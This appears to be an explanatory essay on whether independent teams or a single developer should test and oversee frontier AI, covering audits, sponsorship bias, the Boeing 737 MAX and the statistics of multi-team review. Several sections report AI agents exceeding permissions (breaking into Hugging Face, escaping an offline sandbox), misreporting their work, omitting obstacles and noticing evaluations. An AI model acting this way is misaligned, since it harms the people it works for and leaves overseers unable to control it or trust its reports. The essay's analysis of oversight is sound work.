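# Independent review by several teams or control by a single developer: who should test and oversee potentially dangerous AI projects

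## What is the choice between independent review and control by one developer?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer of a model trains it and holds its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The developer then tests the model for danger and decides what to do with it. Under independent review, people the developer does not employ would do part of that work. They might only run tests, or they might also publish their findings or have some power over the decision.

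The argument for independent review starts with the developer's conflict of interest, since a company that has spent a fortune on a model has every reason to hope that the tests come out well. Those who would leave control with the developer argue that its staff built the system and know where it is likely to break. They can also keep its dangerous details secret, and when one company decides, it is clear who answers for a mistake. Someone could accept both arguments and still not know which arrangement to choose, partly because "control" covers several different things.

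### What a developer decides, and what it tests

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The developer of such a model makes three decisions about it: whether to start the training run, before anyone can know exactly what the finished model will be able to do; whether to use the model inside the company, often to write code and run experiments; and whether to release it to customers.

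Developers have mostly used outside testing to help decide whether to release a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) because a model could work against its developer during internal use, long before any customer sees it. Apollo's example is the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

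A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to. In an internal evaluation, the developer's own staff run the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, describes two stages in the usual internal process. First, staff check whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer then adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

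The first stage is measurement, which can go wrong. For example, a quiz about pathogens may test general microbiology and miss the practical skill needed to make a weapon. The last step of the second stage is to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. Test results can't settle that question.

### Three questions that people run together

The choice involves three questions: who tests potentially dangerous AI, who makes decisions about it, and how many projects build it. Someone who objects to "one company controlling dangerous AI" may have any of the three in mind, and can favor a single organization on one question but several on another.

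The people who test a project may not be the ones who decide what happens to it. An outsider can test a model thoroughly but have no power over the decision. Conversely, American regulators had the authority to refuse the Boeing 737 MAX but left much of the checking to Boeing. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes that followed as a warning against self-certification.

The number of developers building powerful models is separate from the number of teams reviewing them. Five rival companies could each build a powerful model and test only their own, which would mean many projects but no independent review. Alternatively, a single project could build the only such model, and ten outside teams could examine it. The term "concentrated control" fits only where one firm or project alone both knows about a powerful system and decides about it. Calls for "several independent teams" could mean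 more reviewers or more developers, and arguments for the first do not support the second.

### One model under four arrangements

A hypothetical developer tests whether its new model, Kestrel, can carry out AI research by itself. Kestrel scores 47 points, below the danger threshold of 50, and the company wants to give it to its own engineers next week and to customers in two months. But the scoring script wrongly counts some runs as failures because Kestrel solved the task in a way nobody expected, and a correct script would give it 55.

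In the first arrangement, the developer tests and decides alone. The evaluation staff report 47, the executives read "below threshold", and Kestrel goes to the engineers without extra safeguards. A good internal team may find the fault next month, but nobody else can find it.

In the second arrangement, outsiders test and advise, and what happens to Kestrel depends on what the company hired them to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs: confirming the developer's work, testing the same claim by different methods, and supplying expertise or extra hands. A reviewer hired to rerun the research test might well find the error in the script, while one hired to write biology questions would never open it. The Forum notes that replication often uncovers such errors and recommends it for results close to a threshold. If the reviewer gets 55 and tells the company, the company may add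 safeguards and delay the launch, or it may decide that the new scoring is too generous and carry on. The contract determines whether anyone else hears of the disagreement.

In the third arrangement, several independent teams review Kestrel and publish their findings. One reruns the developer's test and gets 55. A second writes its own tasks instead and finds Kestrel strong at coding but poor at choosing which experiments are worth running. A third asks who monitors Kestrel inside the company and learns that the monitoring covers only some of its uses. The developer still makes the decision, but customers, investors, legislators and its own staff can now read all three reports, which do not fully agree.

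Independent review by several teams already exists in part. In November 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found, among other things, that attackers could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. Because the institutes ran a single evaluation together, they could share a mistake, so they were not quite two independent teams. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one outside team, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI).

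In the fourth arrangement, an outside body holds a veto over training, internal use or release. Medicines are regulated this way. Brundage and colleagues recall that approval before sale became compulsory after a drug called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. For Kestrel, the effect of a veto depends on what it covers and what evidence the body uses. If it covers only release, the engineers still get the model next week. If the body reads only the company's own figure of 47, it approves Kestrel and the veto makes no difference. A body with a faulty test of its own could also hold back a harmless model for months. A veto therefore makes good testing more important, because errors in either direction do more harm.

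### What makes a reviewer independent

Calling a reviewer "independent" means little without saying in what respect. There are at least five things a developer may control.

The developer may select the reviewer, and so avoid those known to be difficult. It may also pay the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want payment that does not depend on the result, but note that this isn't enough, because the reviewer may still suspect that the next contract depends on it. The developer may fix the method by supplying its own test and asking the reviewer only to repeat it, whereas Brundage and colleagues would have auditors choose their own measures and criteria. It may press the reviewer to change the conclusions when it comments on a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct errors of fact at that stage and put its objections on the record. The developer may also control publication,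 either outright or through a right to redact specified kinds of information before a report appears.

A reviewer can be free in one of these respects and dependent in another. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's consent, subject to redactions in narrow categories. But Anthropic chose METR. The article lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must meet: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The list doesn't require that someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts who spoke to Reuters worried that both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Independence is therefore a matter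 of degree, and even a reviewer with complete freedom of method may have been picked because the developer expected no trouble.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

All the tests of Kestrel so far, except the question about monitoring, were evaluations of a model. An audit is broader because it checks a whole organisation's claims and practices against a standard. For Brundage and colleagues, an audit includes verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power a training run used. They also say that an audit requires access to non-public information.

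They prefer the wider object because readers can take a correct finding about one model to cover more of the company than it does. They describe four ways this happens, all of which could apply to Kestrel. The reviewers may examine the public Kestrel, with its filters, while an internal version has broader permissions. They may test in March, and the company may connect a new tool in April. Kestrel may refuse dangerous requests in a chat window and still do harm once engineers build it into a system that chains many actions together. Or the public service may be well defended while the weights sit on a poorly guarded server, in which case a thief can run Kestrel with no filters at all.

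An audit costs more and requires more trust from the company, which must open its records and let its staff talk to the auditors. Testing one model for a few weeks requires far less of the company, which partly explains why most outside work so far has been this kind of testing.

### How the argument developed

Independent review had wide support among specialists before it was common. *New Survey*, published in June 2023 by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a poll from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission third-party audits of their models before deploying them. Several other practices had equal support, including testing for dangerous capabilities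 and hiring outsiders to attack the model.

This is good evidence that support for the idea was not confined to a fringe. Company staff, if anything, agreed with the 50 practices as a whole more than academics did. But the researchers picked the experts by hand, partly for their availability, and 41 of them did not answer. The statement also covers only audits that the company itself commissions before deployment, which is the second of the four arrangements applied to the last of the three decisions. Support was weaker for practices that went beyond this. Audits of a company's governance came 31st of the 50 by average agreement, treating internal use as seriously as public release came 45th, and letting researchers from rival companies examine a model came 48th, though even these had more support than opposition. None of the 50 statements proposed that an outside body should be able to stop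 a project, so the 98% figure is not evidence of support for a veto.

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest current case for review in a January 2026 paper. They argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether frontier developers' claims about safety and security are true. Publishing more would not solve the problem, they say, because many of the details should stay secret and take an expert to interpret. They propose that experts see the secret details and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as accountants do. Private auditors would do the work under rules set by governments. They favour this arrangement partly because it keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution.

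The paper grades audits on four levels. At the lowest, one team spends a few weeks on one system and takes much of what the company tells it on trust. The paper describes this as the best that anyone had achieved by the time of writing, and gives a very uncertain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest, several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies check the company continuously and assume that it may be trying to deceive them. That would be the third arrangement in its full form, and the paper says it is not yet feasible. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the answer. That interest matters less because most of the argument can be checked against the record of other industries.

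The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report is the nearest thing to a joint position of the developers. The report says outside assessment can complement internal safety work and corporate governance but does not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and it is hard to compare different assessors' results without technical standards.

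Brundage and colleagues, like the Forum, write that auditing complements internal safety practices, and they say it complements regulation too. Both would leave the internal team in place, but they disagree about whether the developer should decide how closely anybody checks that team's work. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths that the developers judge useful. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that no company can negotiate down, and auditors whose access and income are secure whatever they find.

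As of December 2026, developers mostly decide who tests and oversees their projects, because outside review remains largely voluntary, though some governments have begun to legislate. In September, several of the largest developers signed a White House accord that promises independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now have the first embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within a company for a period with access to its internal systems.

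## Why might a developer misjudge the danger of its own system?

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI for seven years and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, sums up its purpose in a schoolroom image: AI companies should not grade their own homework. The image is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why a company that grades itself would grade too high, rather than just badly. The argument behind it runs roughly like this:

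1. The developer gains if it finds its system safe.
2. If that finding is wrong, the developer bears only part of the harm.
3. The developer chooses the tests, the thresholds and the moment to stop testing.
4. So when the developer makes mistakes, they will tend to be mistakes in the direction of "safe".

The conclusion describes a tendency, so a single test that goes against the developer's interest does not refute it. The premises do not strictly entail the conclusion either, since people with both a motive and an opportunity to tilt a result sometimes choose not to. The argument also needs an explanation of how the developer's interest influences its findings, and evidence that this happens.

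### What the developer gains from "safe"

A developer has a lot to gain from releasing its system. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in mid-November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and competing with Anthropic for business customers. A company in that position loses sales when it holds a model back, and a rival may win them.

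Still, developers do report that their models are dangerous. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, puts it at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for AI self-improvement, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI released the model anyway, after judging that its safeguards were strong enough. Finding that a model is very capable does little harm to a developer's interests if the developer can then conclude that its safeguards will hold. We should expect the incentive to judge a model safe to have the most effect on that later judgement about how much risk remains, where the test results leave the most room for opinion.

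A developer also has reasons to judge the danger correctly. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, and one that breaks into other companies' computers gets its maker into trouble. The developer therefore gains if its system is correctly found safe, but it may lose if that finding is wrong. Whether this is enough to keep it careful depends on how its possible loss compares with everyone else's.

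### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, going ahead with a system is worth $20 billion to the firm that built it and $50 billion to society as a whole, including the firm. There is a 1% chance that the system causes $10 trillion in harm. The firm can lose at most $1 trillion, its entire value, because a bankrupt company cannot pay further claims.

| | The firm | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
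| Gain from going ahead | $20bn | $50bn |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $1tn | $10tn |
| Expected loss at a 1% risk | $10bn | $100bn |
| Expected result | $10bn gain | $50bn loss |
| Risk above which it is better to stop | 2% | 0.5% |

A firm that follows its own interest goes ahead, even though it should not. The last row, which divides the gain by the possible loss, shows that the firm's interest conflicts with the general interest whenever the risk is between 0.5% and 2%.

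The firm in this example correctly believes the risk is 1%, so an outside reviewer who confirmed the figure would not change its decision. The example is therefore a reason to worry about who decides, but not, by itself, about who tests. Misjudgement is a further problem that makes the first one worse. Suppose the true risk is 3%. A selfish but well-informed firm would stop, because its own expected loss would be $30 billion against a gain of $20 billion. If its staff have talked themselves into believing the risk is 1.5%, the firm expects to lose only $15 billion and goes ahead, so even its selfishness no longer protects anyone.

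The result also depends on the firm's shares, which in this example are 40% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. If the worst case were $1 trillion and the firm had to pay for all of it, the firm would be too cautious. It would stop at a risk of 2%, although for everyone together it would be worth going on up to 5%. Makers of useful products can be too cautious for the same reason when they must pay for every injury while most of the benefit goes to their customers. The premise that a developer bears only part of the harm is therefore strongest for disasters that cause more damage than the company is worth. For ordinary accidents, liability law may well be enough.

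Supporters of developer control emphasize liability and reputation, and these pressures are growing. Brundage told Kahn that business customers might demand audits and that insurers might require them for coverage. Kahn adds that once an AI company sells shares to the public, shareholders could sue if an unaudited model caused a disaster and the share price fell. These pressures bring the firm's possible loss closer to the full harm, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth. They also depend on the firm's own estimate of the risk, so they do little to restrain a firm that badly underestimates it. A company that puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in a million will treat it as a cost of $1 million.

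### Choosing the test and choosing when to stop

Brundage, drawing on his time inside an AI company, complains that "they kind of write their own rules." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September flagship model, gives an example. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

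Building a test out of last month's accident was sensible, but the developer also decided which failure to look for and which score to announce. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The developer's result and the institute's can both be correct, since the tasks were different. A developer that chooses its own test therefore influences, perhaps without knowing it, how dangerous its system appears.

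The choice of when to stop testing matters as much. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a certain test by luck. If the team adjusts something after each failure and tries again, up to three attempts in all, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the attempts are independent. The team may have a good reason for each new attempt, such as a bug in the test or a setting that no customer would use.

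### Errors that need no bad faith

A developer can misjudge its own system without anyone lying. In the hypothetical Kestrel example, a faulty script gave the model a score of 47, just below the danger threshold of 50. A score of 53 would have put the launch in doubt, and the team would have searched the logs for mistakes. At 47, the team sees no reason to look. Its checks are honest and the mistakes it finds are real, but it mainly finds those that made the model look dangerous and leaves in place those that made it look safe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means that people demand stronger evidence for conclusions they don't want to accept.

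A launch date creates similar pressure. Everyone at the company can see what another month of testing would delay, but its benefit is uncertain and may be nothing. A tester who wants the extra month therefore has to make a case for it, when a manager who wants to go ahead can simply cite the launch date.

Money may also affect a developer's judgment, since staff at AI companies, including testers, commonly hold shares or options. Any one test result has little effect on most employees' wealth, so probably few of them shade a report to protect their savings. The subtler effect is that the whole staff has staked its savings and careers on the belief that the company is doing something good. Still, some of the people with the most to gain from a finding of "safe" think that someone else should check it. AVERI has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier companies. PYMNTS's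 *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder were among 22 experts who asked policymakers to place auditors inside frontier companies.

The last reason is that testers learn how a system works from the people who built it and pick up their assumptions. This would happen even in a charity, since it doesn't depend on self-interest. If the builders never imagined a certain failure, the testers probably won't write a test for it. A missing test looks just like a pass, so these errors also lean towards judging the system safe. The models may now add to the problem. According to OpenAI, in passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will seem safer than it is to anyone testing it, including outsiders.

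### What drug trials show about sponsors

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from medicine, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions with different funders. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers comparing studies with and without a manufacturer's sponsorship. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials and that earlier reviews had reached similar results.

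Sponsored studies found that the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies did (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to do so. For the overall conclusions that the researchers drew, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51).

On most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they reported all their outcomes, Cochrane found no difference between sponsored studies and others. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the real treatment. The reviewers conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. For example, a company can pass every check while testing its drug against a weak competitor or at a dose that favors it. The conclusions of sponsored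 studies also matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the bias entered when researchers interpreted their results.

Sponsored trials may also succeed more often without any bias, because companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already have good grounds to think the drug works. The comparison can't fully separate this explanation from bias. But it is hard to see how choosing promising drugs would make researchers' conclusions differ from their own results.

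Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Who analysed the data seemed to matter less. Results were favourable in 93% of trials analysed only by industry and 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. If that holds up, an outsider who only reanalyses the developer's data comes in after the most important choices have been made. However, the sample included only highly cited trials, and trials are often highly cited because the treatment worked.

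*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found the opposite pattern, with the independent experiments giving the more favourable estimates. A plausible explanation is that companies use animal experiments to decide whether to fund expensive human trials, and so want accurate results. The written conclusions, however, were more favourable in the industry-funded studies. Of these, 18 of 19 favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry money, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. An AI developer may likewise measure accurately for its own purposes but describe the results too favourably in its summary.

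The medical evidence supports the general claim that sponsors tend to get more favorable results from studies they pay for, but it doesn't show how large this effect is when an AI company looks for danger in its own model. The solid figures concern whether drugs work. For harms, which are closer to what AI safety tests look for, Cochrane had only four papers. In those, sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as others to give a reassuring picture of harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be less likely to do so or nearly three times as likely.

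### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Employees paid by Boeing did much of the checking on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test when the flight-control software MCAS switched on by mistake. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the agency. The company also had a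 reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents said that they felt undue pressure.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also noted signs of undue pressure on the delegated staff.

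Boeing's handling of MCAS fits nearly all of the argument about AI developers. Boeing gained from a finding that MCAS was minor, its own people made the safety assumptions, and the launch schedule put everyone under pressure to move quickly. The exception is the premise that the developer escapes most of the harm. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, regulators around the world grounded its best-selling aircraft for well over a year, and the company paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Boeing had strong selfish reasons to get MCAS right, but it failed because the people who could have stopped the design did not believe, or did not pass on, that it was so dangerous. This is a strong argument against relying on liability and reputation alone.

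Delegated checking can work. Flying became very safe over the decades while the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, and we can't tell from one terrible failure how often the system fails. When Congress changed the law at the end of 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who does the delegated work and made it an offence for managers to interfere with those people.

### What a developer can do from inside

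A developer's staff have the training records, earlier versions of the model and logs of its activity. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A visiting reviewer probably wouldn't have caught this faster. The serious proposals for developer control therefore accept that builders shouldn't evaluate their own work, and try to make the checkers within the company somewhat independent of the builders.

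Jonas Schuett, who also led the GovAI survey, sets out the most developed version in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). The paper borrows the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the teams that make the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second is specialists who support and challenge those teams; at an AI company this might be the safety team. The third is internal audit, which is separate from both. It checks whether the company's way of managing risk works, rather than testing the product, and it reports to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. At Kestrel's developer, nobody reviews the scoring scripts when a result comes out below the threshold. An internal auditor might ask about such reviews, and would then tell the board that there are none.

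Internal audit would help with several of the mechanisms above. An auditor who doesn't report to the person in charge of a launch has less reason to care about meeting the launch date, and Schuett adds that staff would have someone to take their concerns to. He cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to set up good audit departments. He also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. He describes it as an obvious first step but does not claim it would be sufficient.

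Reorganising the firm cannot fully solve this problem, because even a board with perfect information still judges a project by the firm's own gains and losses. In the worked example, the directors will approve a project with a 1% risk and an expected gain of $10 billion, unless the company's charter gives them some wider duty.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, giving its defenders their best example of a developer acting on problems it found itself. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that she told the Wall Street Journal it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. She said it wasn't always honest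 with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would继续 without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up the launch despite commercial reasons to go ahead. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks unaided, which is a selling point, and the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it likes to show new products. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily is also more inclined to overstep, and OpenAI gave up the launch because of this inclination. I think the case shows that a developer will not always find its own system safe.

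However, OpenAI's cancelled launch is weaker evidence against the conflict-of-interest argument than it looks. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is bad for paying customers, so OpenAI's commercial interest roughly matched the public interest. The argument predicts trouble when the two conflict, as with a model that customers would love but that carries a small risk of disaster for everybody else. One cancelled launch also doesn't show how often OpenAI holds a model back after a worrying result. Outsiders know about this case, but they have no list of the times such a result led to a second look and then a release.

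OpenAI also set its own standard for release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original report did not name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Less than two months later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as thezvi quotes it, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems related to the fault that led OpenAI to scrap the GPT-6.1 launch, though it may be much milder, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it. But without the names of the tests, the scores and the pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

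The bar applied only to release, but Mint notes that many of the year's known incidents involved internal models that the company never meant to sell.

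## Do several independent teams catch more errors than one?

The developer's conflict of interest is a reason to let somebody else test its system, but a single outside team would be enough for that. The reason to use several teams is that every team, even an honest and competent one, misses things that another team may find. How much a second or third team adds depends almost entirely on how often different teams miss different things.

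### Detection and false alarms

Suppose that a system has a flaw and that any one team finds it with probability p. Suppose also that the teams are independent in the statistical sense, so that one team's failure tells us nothing about whether the next will fail. All n teams then miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.5, two teams find the flaw 75% of the time, and three find it 87.5% of the time.

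Now suppose the teams share a blind spot, so they all miss the same 30% of flaws. If each team still finds half of all flaws, it must find about 71% of the rest (0.5 divided by 0.7). Three teams together then find 0.7 × (1 − 0.286³), or about 68%, and a hundred teams would find no more than 70%.

| Teams | At least one finds the flaw (independent teams) | At least one finds it (30% common blind spot) | At least one raises a false alarm |
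|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 68% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% | 65% |

A single team does equally well in both cases, so we can't infer from its record how much a second team would add. With the blind spot, the second team adds 14 percentage points and the third adds only 4.

Even without any blind spot, teams can find the same flaws because some flaws are easier to find than others. If each team finds 90% of the easier half of the flaws and 10% of the harder half, one team finds 50% overall, but three together find only about 64%. Adding more teams still helps, but slowly, and ten would find about 83%.

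The last column of the table assumes that each team wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound systems. If ten out of 100 systems have a serious flaw, one team finds five of them and raises nine false alarms. Three teams with the common blind spot find about seven and wrongly flag about 24 sound systems. The two extra teams therefore catch about two more flawed systems and wrongly flag about 15 more sound ones. That may be well worthwhile if the flaws could kill people and a false alarm delays a project by a week, but not if every alarm stops a project for months. If a developer acted only when at least two of the three teams reported a flaw, independent false alarms would fall to about 3%, but detection by independent teams would drop back to 50%. The rule for acting on disagreement therefore matters as much as the number of teams.

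Some false alarms are easy to clear up. Once somebody points to the faulty line in Kestrel's scoring script, for example, anyone can confirm the fault in an afternoon. A dispute over whether the monitoring inside the company is good enough is much harder to settle, because another review may only add another opinion.

A second team also makes it possible to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so if it finds about half of all flaws, there are roughly 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 of them, which leaves about five. This method also assumes that the teams are independent. If they share a blind spot, their lists overlap more than they should and the estimate comes out too low. The more alike the teams are, the more it is likely to understate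 the number of remaining flaws.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Reviewers of a dangerous project must often judge an argument that some disaster almost certainly won't happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such arguments need checking even when they look watertight. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

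P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In their example, the report gives a risk of 10⁻⁹. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

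One in 1,000 is probably a fair guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals give. They also report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and copying.

If a review that catches nine in ten flaws finds none, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to about one in 10,000 and the risk of catastrophe to about 10⁻⁷. A second, fully independent review of the same quality would lower the risk to about 10⁻⁸. But if both reviews share a blind spot that hides 5% of flaws, the second lowers the risk only to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and further reviews with the same blind spot lower it very little.

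The correction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. As Ord and colleagues note, allowing for a flawed argument might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the thousandfold jump doesn't apply to AI. However, a safety argument about AI is probably much shakier than one about physics. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1%, with a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and a 20% risk if it is. The true figure is then 2.9%. If a review that catches nine flaws in ten finds none, the figure falls to about 1.2%. This effect is proportionally smaller than in the physics example, but far more lives may depend on it because the risk is so much larger.

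### Which errors a second team can catch

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in its calculations, its model of the particular case, or the general theory behind that model. An independent team that repeats the work has a good chance of catching a mistake in the calculations, but it may miss errors in the model or the theory.

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had expected between 4 and 8. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew. The designers, at Los Alamos, understood the relevant physics and had every reason to take care, but they left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. A second team repeating the same calculation would have confirmed the wrong answer.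 A team that built its own model would have had to decide for itself which reactions to include, so it might have caught the error, although it might equally have left out lithium-7 for the same reason.

Sometimes a whole profession makes the same mistake. For more than 30 years, biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46, even though there were many laboratories and anyone with a good microscope could have recounted them.

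Outsiders did find a flaw in the safety argument for one particle collider. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York turned on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, whether or not such collisions are safe. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than 10⁻¹² a year, below the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The experts had missed a real flaw, but their conclusion was right. Likewise, finding a flaw in a developer's safety argument does not show that the system is dangerous.

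A single team can get some of the same benefit by finding several separate arguments for its conclusion. In a 2008 analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, two researchers argued that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate, that one which didn't evaporate would keep its electric charge, and that stable, neutral black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail. Because the arguments differ, they make a stronger case, even from the same two people, than three teams all relying on one argument would.

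### Experiments with separate teams

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority result, overriding any version that made a mistake. The method relies on the assumption that separately written programs will fail independently.

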